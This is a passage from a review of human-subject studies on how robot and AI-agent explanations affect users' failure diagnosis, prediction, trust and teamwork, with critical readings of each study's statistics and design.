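Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, varied the amount of detail instead. Expert gamers tend to have good attention and may be able to take in more information during a mission, so fuller explanations might suit them better. Zhou divided 42 people into three levels of gaming expertise, based on how often they played and how well they did on a practice task. She found no evidence that matching the detail to their expertise improved their experience, but with an average of only 14 people per level, she could easily have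 missed a modest benefit. The result also doesn't show whether newcomers prefer explanations based on beliefs and experts prefer ones based on goals, because people who are experienced at games don't necessarily know rescue work.

Participants who reported a heavier workload were less satisfied with the explanations. An agent might therefore do better to adapt to how busy its user is than to how often the user plays games. However, unhelpful explanations could also have made the mission feel harder, leading participants to report a heavier workload.

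A longer study in Kaptein's thesis tested whether explanations changed what children did. Children aged 6 to 14 with diabetes used the support system for two and a half to three months. At different times, the system gave them cognitive explanations, emotional explanations or none. The children followed its suggestions, such as playing a quiz or watching a video about diabetes, more often when it did not explain them. Kaptein found no other effects, for example on how often they continued a quiz or asked for another tip.

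He had expected explanations to motivate the children, and he does not settle what caused the result. Perhaps children find a quiz less inviting once they hear that it is meant to teach them about their illness. If so, adapting to children would sometimes mean waiting to explain until they ask.

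## Which explanations help a user find out why a robot failed?

Most of the surveys described so far asked people which explanation they preferred, so the answers couldn't be scored as right or wrong. Researchers who stage a robot's failure know its cause and can check whether users diagnose it correctly. They can also ask users how to fix the problem, which someone standing next to a stuck robot needs to know.

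The "cause" of a robot's failure can refer to any of several events that led to it. Honig and Oron-Gilad define a failure as behaviour that departs from what the robot should do, an error as the bad state inside the system that led to the failure, and a fault as whatever produced the error. In their example, poor lighting is the fault and a mistake in recognising a face is the error. An explanation of a failure can therefore be true without identifying the fault.

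### A robot in a kitchen

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a one-armed robot that carries items such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, such as the item being out of reach or hidden behind something. With five items, that made 30 different failures, each with one correct remedy.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and dropped 10 who made no mistakes before seeing any explanations, assuming they were not novices. The other 70 first diagnosed six failures unaided. They were then split into five groups that received different explanations, and each person diagnosed twelve more failures. The table shows the explanations for a hidden object, with the two longest shortened.

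| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Context | The robot could not find the object because it "is hidden from view". |
| Action with history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| Context with history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it was hidden. |

Participants saw their score after each failure, so even the group without explanations could improve with practice. Das and colleagues therefore compared how much each group's F1 score improved. F1 is lower when people miss causes or name wrong ones.

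People who learned the circumstance improved more at identifying the cause than people with no explanation (p = 0.001) and people who learned only what the robot had done (p = 0.014). The test statistics give a rough idea of the size of these advantages in standard deviations, assuming 14 people per group:

- context against no explanation: 3.73 × √(1/28 + 1/14) ≈ 1.2
- context against action: 2.92 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 0.8

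Both are large. Context also helped people choose the right remedy more often than no explanation did (p = 0.007).

Das and colleagues also recommend including history, but their evidence for this is weaker. People whose explanations included history did better on causes (p = 0.003) and remedies (p = 0.006) than people who got no explanation. However, about half of them were also told the circumstance, which could account for much of the benefit. Isolating the effect of history requires comparing explanations with and without it, but the significant differences that Das and colleagues report for history are all with the group that got no explanation.

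Explanations helped most when the fault was hidden inside the robot's hardware or software. For these faults, people given explanations that included context with history identified both causes (p = 0.002) and remedies (p = 0.044) better than people given no explanation. For faults visible in the scene, these explanations helped people identify the cause, but no style significantly improved their choice of remedy.

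### A robot that runs low on power

Robb and colleagues adapted these styles for their inspection robot and randomly assigned 238 people to five groups. Everyone watched two successful missions and then five failed ones, and diagnosed each failure before and after reading the robot's explanation. The table gives shortened versions of the low-battery explanations and shows how people's answers changed after reading each style.

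| Style | Low-battery example | Correct diagnoses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated goal (control) | My goal was to get from A to B. | Little change | Little change |
| Action | I could not follow my planned path. | No improvement | Little change |
| Action with history | I set out, then slowed to a stop and could not continue. | No improvement | Rose |
| Context | I could not get there because I was low on power. | Rose | Rose |
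| Context with history | I set out, then slowed to a stop because I was low on power. | Rose | Rose |

Only the two styles that included the circumstance improved diagnosis, and both did significantly better than each of the other three. The action with history style made people more confident, but their accuracy was slightly lower than the control group's, though not significantly.

Robb and colleagues call this misplaced confidence. They did not test why it happens, but one likely reason is that the history repeated what people had just seen in the video. People can take text that matches what they saw as confirmation of their diagnosis, even if it contains nothing about the cause, just as they can mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. An operator with misplaced confidence is worse off than a puzzled one because she has less reason to check her diagnosis.

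Explanations that gave both context and history earned the most trust, and those that restated the goal earned the least. Trust was significantly higher with context and history than with the restated goal or the action, but not significantly higher than with context alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a robot gains trust by adding history to an explanation that already gives context. Trust was also not significantly lower when the robot gave history without context, which had left people confident but no better informed.

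The control group also provides a test of goal-based explanations. Stating only the goal after a failure did little to change diagnosis or confidence, although goals had seemed almost as useful as beliefs in Kopecka and colleagues' survey of household robots. Malle's theory predicts this weak effect, since people explain unintended events by causes, and the goal of reaching Point B is a reason for setting out, not a cause of stopping halfway. Viewers had also already watched two successful missions, so they could probably guess the goal.

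This result applies only to the overall goal of a mission. A more specific goal, such as "I was trying to reach the charging dock", would have been a strong hint about the battery. Every group received some text, so the experiment can't show whether stating only the goal is better than giving no explanation.

### A "because" that stops too early

An explanation can contain the word "because" and still leave out the fault. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a real robot that picks up a screw and places it in a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. An experimenter sabotaged the work in three ways. Each participant saw all three kinds of sabotage and all three of these kinds of explanation, one per video:

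- **No reason:** the robot reported only that it could not complete its task.
- **Failed step:** the robot reported, for example, that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one.
- **Actual cause:** the robot checked its assumptions as it worked, and when one proved false, it named the problem before attempting the next step.

The table shows how many people then picked the right cause from a list.

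| Fault | No reason | Failed step | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the failed step raised users' accuracy only from 39% to 45% on average across the three faults, while naming the actual cause raised it to 73%. In Honig and Oron-Gilad's terms, the failed-step explanation gives the error and omits the fault. When the bin was empty, 52% of people who read this explanation concluded that the robot could not detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of people who were given no reason. Anyone who made this mistake would presumably have inspected the camera when the robot needed more screws.

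People who were told which step had failed nevertheless felt better informed. On seven-point scales, their average confidence in their diagnosis was 5.72, compared with 5.21 when the robot gave no reason, and their average agreement that the explanation had helped them understand was 4.85, compared with 2.41. Robb and colleagues found the same pattern for action with history, in a different task and with different wording. Naming the actual cause got the highest ratings on both scales (6.00 and 5.91). The ratings were therefore in the right order, but they made naming the failed step look much more useful than it was.

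A flaw in the comparison is that the robot naming the actual cause also spoke up earlier. People liked its timing better, which may have contributed to its ratings for trust and intelligence. Timing is less likely to explain the gap in diagnoses.

### From diagnosis to repair

Getting a real robot moving again is harder than choosing the cause of a failure from a list. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot help one put household objects on a shelf. When the robot failed, it stated either the action it could not do, that action and the cause of the failure, or the cause and the last step it had completed.

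In the first round, the benefit of a fuller explanation depended on the type of failure. When the robot could not pick up an object, people easily dealt with the problem whatever the robot said. When the destination was out of the robot's reach, only 18% of people who heard the action alone put the object in the right place, compared with 61% of those who heard the fullest explanation. Khanna and colleagues think many of those who misplaced it used the upper shelf because they had not realised the lower one was the problem.

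In the fullest version, the robot also ended by asking people to put the object on the shelf location "that is out of my reach", while in the shortest version it said only "Place it for me". The better instruction may account for much of the result, so this is weak evidence that including history helps.

For objects that were too heavy, people did worst when the explanation gave the action and cause, with a success rate of 55%, compared with 82% for the action alone and 97% for the fullest version. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people when it doesn't point to a solution. However, only 11 people heard each of the two shorter versions, so the drop from 82% to 55% is a difference of three people. Although success differed significantly between the three versions, satisfaction with the explanations did not.

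An accurate explanation also fails if the listener doesn't know its terms. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an online game in which people followed a robot's requests for help. Players who saw labels or other reference information succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 48% for those who did not. In one task, players had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Those who could not see the labels did better when the request also described the part's shape or colour. This is a correlation, since the people who wrote the requests chose what to include. But it makes sense that descriptions would help, because someone who has never heard of a lidar can still find "the black cylinder on top".

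### Robots that only seem easier to understand

People can feel that a robot is transparent even if it explains nothing. In Roesler (2023), *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of stacked disks, with an industrial robot arm. The robot pointed to each move and the person carried it out, checking it against a printed solution. Beforehand, half read that the robot was a colleague called Paul with human characteristics, and the rest read that it was a tool called PR-5 with technical specifications.

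The robot eventually made a mistake. For some people, it indicated a legal but wrong move, which Roesler expected them to understand because a person might make the same one. For others, it broke the rules by directing a large disk onto a smaller one. Average trust fell from 85 to 64 on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two names or the two mistakes.

People rated Paul as more transparent than PR-5 (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale), although they had no more insight into how Paul worked. Roesler warns that such an illusion of transparency could give people a wrong mental model. People also rated the robot's purpose, which covers its apparent motives and good intentions, higher after the legal mistake than after the illegal one (3.38 against 3.05).

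These findings are fragile. People did not rate Paul as significantly more humanlike than PR-5, or the legal mistake as significantly easier to understand, so neither manipulation clearly worked as intended. The sample was smaller than planned. Roesler also tested three effects on each of four scales, and a strict correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004 (0.05/12). The results for transparency (p = 0.011) and purpose (p = 0.016) are both above that threshold. Participants did not have to say why the robot had failed, so the experiment suggests that people can feel informed without being informed, but it did not measure this.

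A newer experiment shows that trust is just as poor a guide to how much a robot has explained. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot that made various mistakes. After failing to grasp a piece or putting one in the wrong place, the robot either carried on silently, apologised and admitted that something might have gone wrong, or apologised, named the mistake and corrected it. Both apologies earned more trust than silence, with no significant difference between them, even though the robot didn't identify the mistake in the vaguer one.

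### Explanations by people who know the answer

Three experiments with different tasks provide strong evidence that naming the circumstance helps people diagnose a failure. But in all three, people chose or identified a cause just after reading an explanation that named it. Someone who reads "low on power" and then selects "low battery" may have learned nothing else about the robot. A harder test would be to have people diagnose a later failure without any explanation.

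The failures in Das and colleagues' study were also simpler than real ones, because each had a single cause and a single remedy. A real inspection robot might stop because its battery is weak and a detour around a blocked route has used up the charge. A user told only about the battery would leave the route blocked. Most of the participants were lay people, and Robb and colleagues note that expert operators may find context with history too wordy, as their group's earlier work with operators of underwater vehicles suggests.

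The most serious limit is that Das and colleagues, like Robb and colleagues, wrote their first explanations by hand, whereas a working robot has to diagnose itself. Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write context-with-history explanations from the robot's state. In an office it had not been trained on, the network's explanations were right 82% of the time on average. In a second study with 41 people, its explanations helped about as much as handwritten ones. But the groups were small, and the researchers had picked the best of ten trained networks by testing them on the same office failures that participants then saw.

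Language models can now generate these explanations without templates. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, used one to narrate a home robot's work from its camera images, joint readings and plan. *RAIDER* (2025) describes a system that explained failures correctly 89% of the time. Nearly half of its mistakes came from skipping a necessary check, and about a quarter from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right information. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for failures to locate an object but 79% for errors in the robot's record of the state of its surroundings.

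Newer models will probably do better, but some explanations will still name the wrong cause. None of the experiments with handwritten explanations tested how this affects users. People became more confident even when an explanation gave no cause, so a false cause would probably make them at least as confident. A technician might then replace a working battery before checking anything else.

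## Which styles help users predict an agent and act well alongside it?

Agents fail only occasionally. Most of the time, users need to anticipate what an agent will do and fit their own actions around it. Explanations may help with this. Sanchez and colleagues report that earlier research found that understanding a system's inner workings can improve people's performance with it and help them transfer their skills. But a working agent often has time for only a sentence about a single action.

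### A car that brakes by itself

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked by itself when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared in the road. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard no message.

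The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed significantly. Drivers who heard only the action ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing the reason made no difference for drivers who did not hear the action.

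Drivers who heard both the action and the reason kept to the road best, but they reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that the longer message was too much to take in while driving. They also suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to steering. The researchers recommend the full message for critical situations and the reason alone for others.

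The evidence for that advice is weak. The test statistic for leaving the road (F = 6.92) gives a p-value of about 0.011, but a strict correction for six measures would require a value below 0.0083 (0.05/6). The experiment also gives no evidence that hearing a reason alone is safer than hearing nothing. It does suggest that announcing an action without a reason can make some people drive worse.

### Who was at fault?

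A driver has a second or two to use an explanation, but a passenger in a fully autonomous car has longer. After a near miss, the passenger may want to know who broke the rules. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes a test of such explanations with 101 people in the UK. They looked at 24 driving scenarios, each a series of pictures with captions supposedly written by an autonomous car. The cars drove on the right and some road signs were invented, so knowledge of British roads was of limited use.

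Each person saw captions in one of four styles:

- **Why:** the car acted because of a circumstance, such as another driver's offence.
- **Why not:** the car did not do something else because of that circumstance.
- **What if:** a certain action would have a certain outcome.
- **What:** the car took a certain action.

Participants then took a quiz about scenes without explanations. They answered ten questions about who had or had not broken the rules, ten about what the car would do next, and ten about which statement best fitted the scene. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 7.5 correct answers out of 30.

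| Style | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People who read the contrastive "why not" captions scored highest. They did significantly better than the plain "why" group at assigning fault (p = 0.007) and predicting what the car would do (p = 0.04), but Omeiza does not report a significant difference between the two groups on the quiz as a whole. The plain "why" captions got better ratings, however (p = 0.048). *Towards Accountability*, an earlier publication of the study by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, concludes that the type of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions.

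The quiz is a better test than asking people to name a cause they have just read, because it made them apply what they had learned to scenes without captions. But the road rules in the "why not" captions may have helped them, rather than the contrast. For near misses and collisions, Omeiza's template for "why not" captions called for an emphatic statement of the relevant road rule or sign, while the template for "why" captions only named the offence. One "why not" caption ends by explaining that vehicles on a side road must yield to those on the main road. In a world with unfamiliar signs, such sentences taught people the rules they would need for the quiz. Winikoff's contrastive explanations contained no facts that his full ones lacked. A fairer test of contrast would include the same rule in both styles.

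### The same content in four formats

Users can prefer one style of explanation but perform better with another, even when both contain the same information. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) explained a simulated car's policy, the complete set of rules it used to choose its actions on a three-lane highway. They wrote the policy as a decision tree, a paragraph, a simplified and indented text, and a program made of if-else statements.

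The 231 participants watched four eight-second videos and predicted the car's next few actions after each. They then repeated the prediction tasks with one version of the policy to help them. After allowing for their earlier scores, people with the decision tree got an estimated 1.3 more predictions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the paragraph. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree.

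The tree may have worked better because readers can follow one branch and ignore the rest, whereas readers of a text have to find the relevant sentence. The result applies to explanations that people consult while making a prediction. It doesn't show which format they would remember best, or whether a driver could use a tree at highway speed.

### Opening up a learned agent

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have no written goals or beliefs to report, so researchers can instead display some of what the software computes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two such displays on 124 students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science.

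One display was a set of reward bars. The agent's estimate of the future reward from an action is the sum of separate estimates for each type of reward:

total for an action = reward type 1 + reward type 2 + …

In an invented example, the agent can attack a large enemy fort or a small one. It expects the large fort to bring 120 points for harming enemies and −50 for harm to its friends, for a total of 70. It expects 70 and −10 from the small fort, for a total of 60. The totals show only that it slightly prefers the large fort. The bars also show that it accepts more harm to its friends in exchange for more damage to the enemy.

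The other display was an attention map, often called a saliency map. To make one, the software changes one property of an object, such as whether it is a friend or an enemy, and measures how much the agent's estimates change. The more they change, the brighter the object appears.

The students saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 points in a simple war game, they predicted which of four targets the agent would attack, and then saw its choice along with any explanation. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

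Only students who saw both displays described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, assuming groups of similar size. Students also learned different things from the two displays. Eight students, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for harming its friends even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned these estimates while still trying random moves, some of which hit friends. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps.

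No display consistently led to the best predictions, and no group's predictions improved over the session. At three of the 14 points, students with both displays made the worst predictions and students with neither made the best. For example, some students without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some with both displays tried to take everything they had seen into account. Students with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

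The students therefore learned something about how the agent worked that did not reliably help them predict its next move. A prediction test can thus miss part of a user's mental model. A developer looking for flaws would want the reward bars, but an operator with a few seconds to anticipate a move might do better with a simple rule of thumb.

### Explaining causes in sentences

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* describes a way to explain learned agents in words. The 2019 paper used an agent that played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise armies and destroy their opponents. The method has four steps:

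1. People draw a graph of causes and effects in the game. For example, more supply depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy.
2. While the agent trains, software estimates how strongly each quantity affects the next.
3. To answer a "why" question, the software names the action's immediate effect and the final goal, leaving out any steps in between.
4. To answer a "why not" question, it works out the same chain for the foil and reports only what differs.

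In one example, a user asks why the agent did not build barracks. The answer is that having more supply depots was more desirable, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. This combines a circumstance with a goal, in the terms used earlier.

The researchers divided 120 online workers equally between four conditions. The workers watched five clips of the game, and everyone except the group without explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Half of these predictions involved new behaviour that the workers could work out by combining explanations they had seen. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always chose "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

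| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| One quantity the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given causal explanations made significantly better predictions than people given no explanation (p = 0.006) or an explanation that named a single quantity (p = 0.034). People given the more detailed version did not do significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.097). The averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". On that scoring, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, and people with no explanation got about 4.2.

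People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than those that named one quantity, but they did not feel that they understood significantly more. Robb and colleagues found the opposite problem, misplaced confidence, so people can underestimate what they have learned as well as overestimate it.

The explanations can only be as accurate as the hand-drawn graph and the estimates attached to it. The researchers checked them by using the estimates to predict the agent's actions. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, so the walker's users could get fluent causal explanations that often didn't match what it did.

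A newer experiment, in *CausalXRL* (2026), also asks people to predict an agent's behaviour, and compares causal models with scores for how much each feature of the situation mattered. But only the people who saw the scores could look back through earlier states of the game. A difference between the groups could therefore come from looking back rather than from the explanations, so the experiment can't cleanly confirm or overturn the StarCraft result.

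### Explaining a guess about someone's goal

Contrastive explanations can also help people follow software that watches a player and works out what the player is trying to do. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to storage places in a warehouse. Their method measures how strongly the moves so far favour one goal over another:

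weight of evidence = log (probability of goal A given the moves / probability of goal B given the moves)

With natural logarithms, a weight of 0 means the goals are equally likely, and 0.69 means goal A is twice as likely as goal B. To answer "Why goal A?", the software cites the move after which the weight was highest. To answer "Why not goal B?", it cites the move after which the weight was lowest and adds what the player would have done if heading for goal B, such as going up instead of right.

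Sixty online workers watched six ten-second clips and tried to name the goal the software had predicted, half of them with these explanations and half without. Those with explanations did better, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers excluded the answers of 22 people who had finished in under two minutes. An answer to "Why goal A?" may also reveal that the software predicted goal A, which could explain some of the advantage. People with explanations did not rate the software as significantly more predictable.

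### Showing what would have happened

An agent in a simulator can act out an alternative instead of describing it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with trained agents driving on a simulated highway. At a chosen moment, the software makes the car take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for a few more steps. Viewers see this path beside the one the car actually took.

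Most moments on a highway are dull, so the software looks for choices that mattered. It compares the agent's own estimates of future reward at the ends of the two paths:

importance = |value at the end of the real path − value at the end of the alternative|

Suppose overtaking a truck leads to a state worth 9 and staying behind it leads to one worth 4. The importance of this moment is the difference, 5, so it would appear in a summary before a moment where the two choices led to states worth 7 and 6.5.

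Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different preferences for speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. In two studies, people ranked an agent's preferences after seeing the alternative paths, reward bars or both, and each time the combination produced better understanding than either display alone. Like Anderson and colleagues' result, this suggests that different displays can complement each other. The paths show the consequences of a choice, and the bars show how much the agent values them. But ranking an agent's preferences differs from predicting its next move, and Anderson and colleagues found that a combination could improve understanding while making some predictions worse.

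Showing users alternative actions does not always help, either. In *ACTER* (2024), 60 people saw explanations of an agent's failures. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. The fuller explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. They had to connect a long chain of events, whereas viewers in Amitai and colleagues' highway study could see two short paths side by side.

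Counterfactuals can also describe situations in which the agent would have acted differently. In *RACCER* (2023), people who saw counterfactuals of this kind then predicted agents' actions with 76% accuracy. Everyone in the experiment saw counterfactuals, made by one of two methods, so there was no group without them for comparison. Users may not like counterfactuals much, since they got slightly lower ratings in the self-driving car study by Gyevnar and colleagues.

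These learned agents are from an earlier generation of AI. Anderson and colleagues' agent chose between four targets, and Amitai and colleagues' cars had five possible actions. Sanchez and colleagues note that newer agents adapt and act across a user's files, applications and the web. Showing a bar for every option is impractical when an agent can do almost anything on a computer, and users who have learned to predict an agent may have to relearn how after it changes. The distinction between describing an agent and predicting it should still apply, because it concerns how people use information rather than how an agent works.

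### Working as a team

Predicting what an agent will do helps a teammate only if it changes what the teammate does. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, by Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, tested this in the early 2010s with a game in which a person and a BDI agent had to find six coloured blocks and deliver them in the right order. The two could not see each other, and only one could be in a room at a time. Good teams avoided searching the same room twice or fetching the same block.

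Sixteen people played once with an agent that explained its actions and once with an agent that did not. Both agents reported what they saw and did, for example "Room B2 is empty". The explaining agent also gave its goals, for example, that it was going to Room B3 to search for an orange block.

| Measure | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
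| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| People who found the amount of information just enough | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The explanations improved people's sense of what the agent was doing (p = 0.030) but not the team's speed (p = 0.95). They also did not significantly improve people's sense of the agent's reasons, even though they added those reasons. Harbers and colleagues doubt that a larger experiment would have found a difference in speed. But completion times typically varied by 80 to 120 seconds between people, so a study of 16 people could easily have missed a half-minute improvement.

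Harbers and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of improvement. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as better coordination saved. Luck in finding blocks also added noise, as did mistakes such as confusing yellow with light green. Several players assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, which it did, so its explanations gave them no reason to change their approach. The game was also simple enough that people could usually work out the agent's goal from its actions.

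The last two reasons suggest that the explanations gave people little they could act on. Players already knew which blocks the team needed and what the agent had seen, so its goals rarely surprised them. Harbers and colleagues propose testing a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one. If that agent explained that it had skipped a room because it could not tell the red block from the green one, its partner would know to fetch the block.

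## How much should an explanation say?

Designers have to decide how many reasons an explanation should give and how detailed each should be. Too little information can mislead users, but they may stop reading if there is too much. In the block-fetching game, adding the agent's goals to its messages made them longer but didn't make the team faster.

### Soundness and completeness

Suppose the inspection robot stops because a parked van forced it to take a detour, and its charge no longer covers the rest of the route. These invented explanations are all true:

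| | One reason | Both reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed** | I have 12% charge left, and the rest of my route needs 15%. | I have 12% charge left, and the rest of my route needs 15%. A parked van added 200 metres to my trip. |
| **Brief** | My charge is too low. | My charge is too low, and I had to take a detour. |

The explanations on the right are more complete because they give more of the relevant reasons. Those in the top row are sounder, if soundness means the amount of accurate detail in each reason. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed both terms from logic and defined soundness more strictly, as how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. By their definition, "my charge is too low" is perfectly sound, but "my battery is empty" is not.

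Kulesza and colleagues tested both qualities with a music recommender. The software found listeners with tastes similar to the user's and picked artists those people played. It then chose songs by these artists through a vote among 100 decision trees, which used features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why the software had chosen it.

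| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the software's certainty, a chart of the whole process | Three of the four best mental models, most trust |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the software's certainty | Mostly poor mental models |
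| High | Low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Some of the worst mental models |
| Low | High | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the software's certainty, a chart of the whole process | Second-best mental models on average, least trust |

The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements about the recommender from correct ones, then rescaling the result from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people.

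Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People in the two groups with the most complete explanations mentioned more features that the software used (5.5 per person, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). The two groups that saw the real trees expressed about twice as many doubts and requests for more detail as the others (7.0 per person against 3.3). The group that saw the trees but not the chart of the whole process had accurate details but little to connect them, which may be why its mental models were among the worst.

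Oversimplifying caused a different problem by making people doubt the explanations. One person who saw only a single feature per song could not understand why the software seemed to keep using loudness and ignore everything else. This person was right to be suspicious, because the software was also using other features. But people in this group also doubted that their explanations were complete, even though they were as complete as any in the experiment. One implausible statement may lead readers to distrust the accurate ones around it.

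Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the ranking. Kulesza and colleagues treated the study as qualitative. The participants also had up to two hours and a researcher who kept asking them for reasons. An operator watching several robots would have much less time to study a sample of decision trees.

### Several brief reasons

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to autonomous underwater vehicles. The participants were 21 experts who worked on software for these vehicles, including operators and engineers. Each watched three videos of a mission in which an operator asked a chat assistant about the vehicle's behaviour. The assistant took its reasons from a decision tree that the researchers built from an expert's spoken explanations of missions. Brief reasons came from the top of the tree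 and detailed ones from the ends of its branches.

Seven people saw each version of the assistant. In one exchange, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The replies below are reworded, and the ratings are averages over all three videos.

| Version | Reply | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth. | 5.86 |
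| Several detailed reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix at the start of its survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. | 5.31 |
| One detailed reason | It is taking a GPS fix at the start of its survey to improve the data. | 5.00 |

The reasons in these replies are competing guesses, unlike the low charge and the detour, which both contributed to the inspection robot's stop. Communication underwater is slow and unreliable, so the assistant often has to infer what the vehicle is doing. It labels each guess with a confidence level, and both guesses in this exchange had medium confidence, meaning 40% to 80%. If those figures are accurate, an assistant that gives only one medium-confidence reason will be wrong 20% to 60% of the time.

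In one video, the assistant had more data by the time the operator asked again, and its most likely reason changed. People who had read several reasons had already seen the new one, but to those who had read only one, the assistant seemed to switch to a reason it had never mentioned. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this apparent switch hurt the single-reason version and may also explain why people trusted that version least (68%, against 72% for several brief reasons and 77% for several detailed ones). The differences in trust were not statistically significant.

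The researchers conclude that an assistant should give several reasons and word them briefly, but their evidence is stronger for brevity than for giving several reasons. Several brief reasons scored significantly higher than several detailed ones. No group saw one brief reason, because the researchers thought it would leave out too much to be useful, so only the two detailed versions differed just in the number of reasons. Their scores (5.31 and 5.00) were not significantly different after a correction for multiple tests.

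Even the significant result is less certain than it looks. The researchers used a test that ranks all the scores and compares the groups' average ranks. With one score for each of 21 people, and no ties, the largest possible value of the test statistic is

12 / (21 × 22) × 7 × [(4 − 11)² + (11 − 11)² + (18 − 11)²] ≈ 17.8

This would require everyone in the top group to score higher than everyone in the middle group, and everyone in the middle group higher than everyone in the bottom group. The researchers report 17.846, although their groups' scores overlapped heavily. The test must therefore have counted several ratings from each person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

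The scores were also participants' own ratings of how far the explanations had increased their understanding. Nobody tested whether they knew why the vehicle was rising. They had rated their knowledge of such vehicles above 6 out of 7 before they started, so they may have been rating how easy the replies were to read. Ratings also changed over the session, and by the third video, people who got one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work. The question in that video was of a different kind, about why the vehicle was not visiting a target, so the change may come from the question rather than from practice.

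Soundness helped in the music study when explanations were also complete, but it did not help in the underwater study. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies define soundness differently. The least sound explanation in the music study misdescribed how the software worked, while the brief replies about the vehicle were true and only left out detail. The results are compatible with the rule that explanations can be brief as long as they are not false.

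### Shortening an explanation with a contrast

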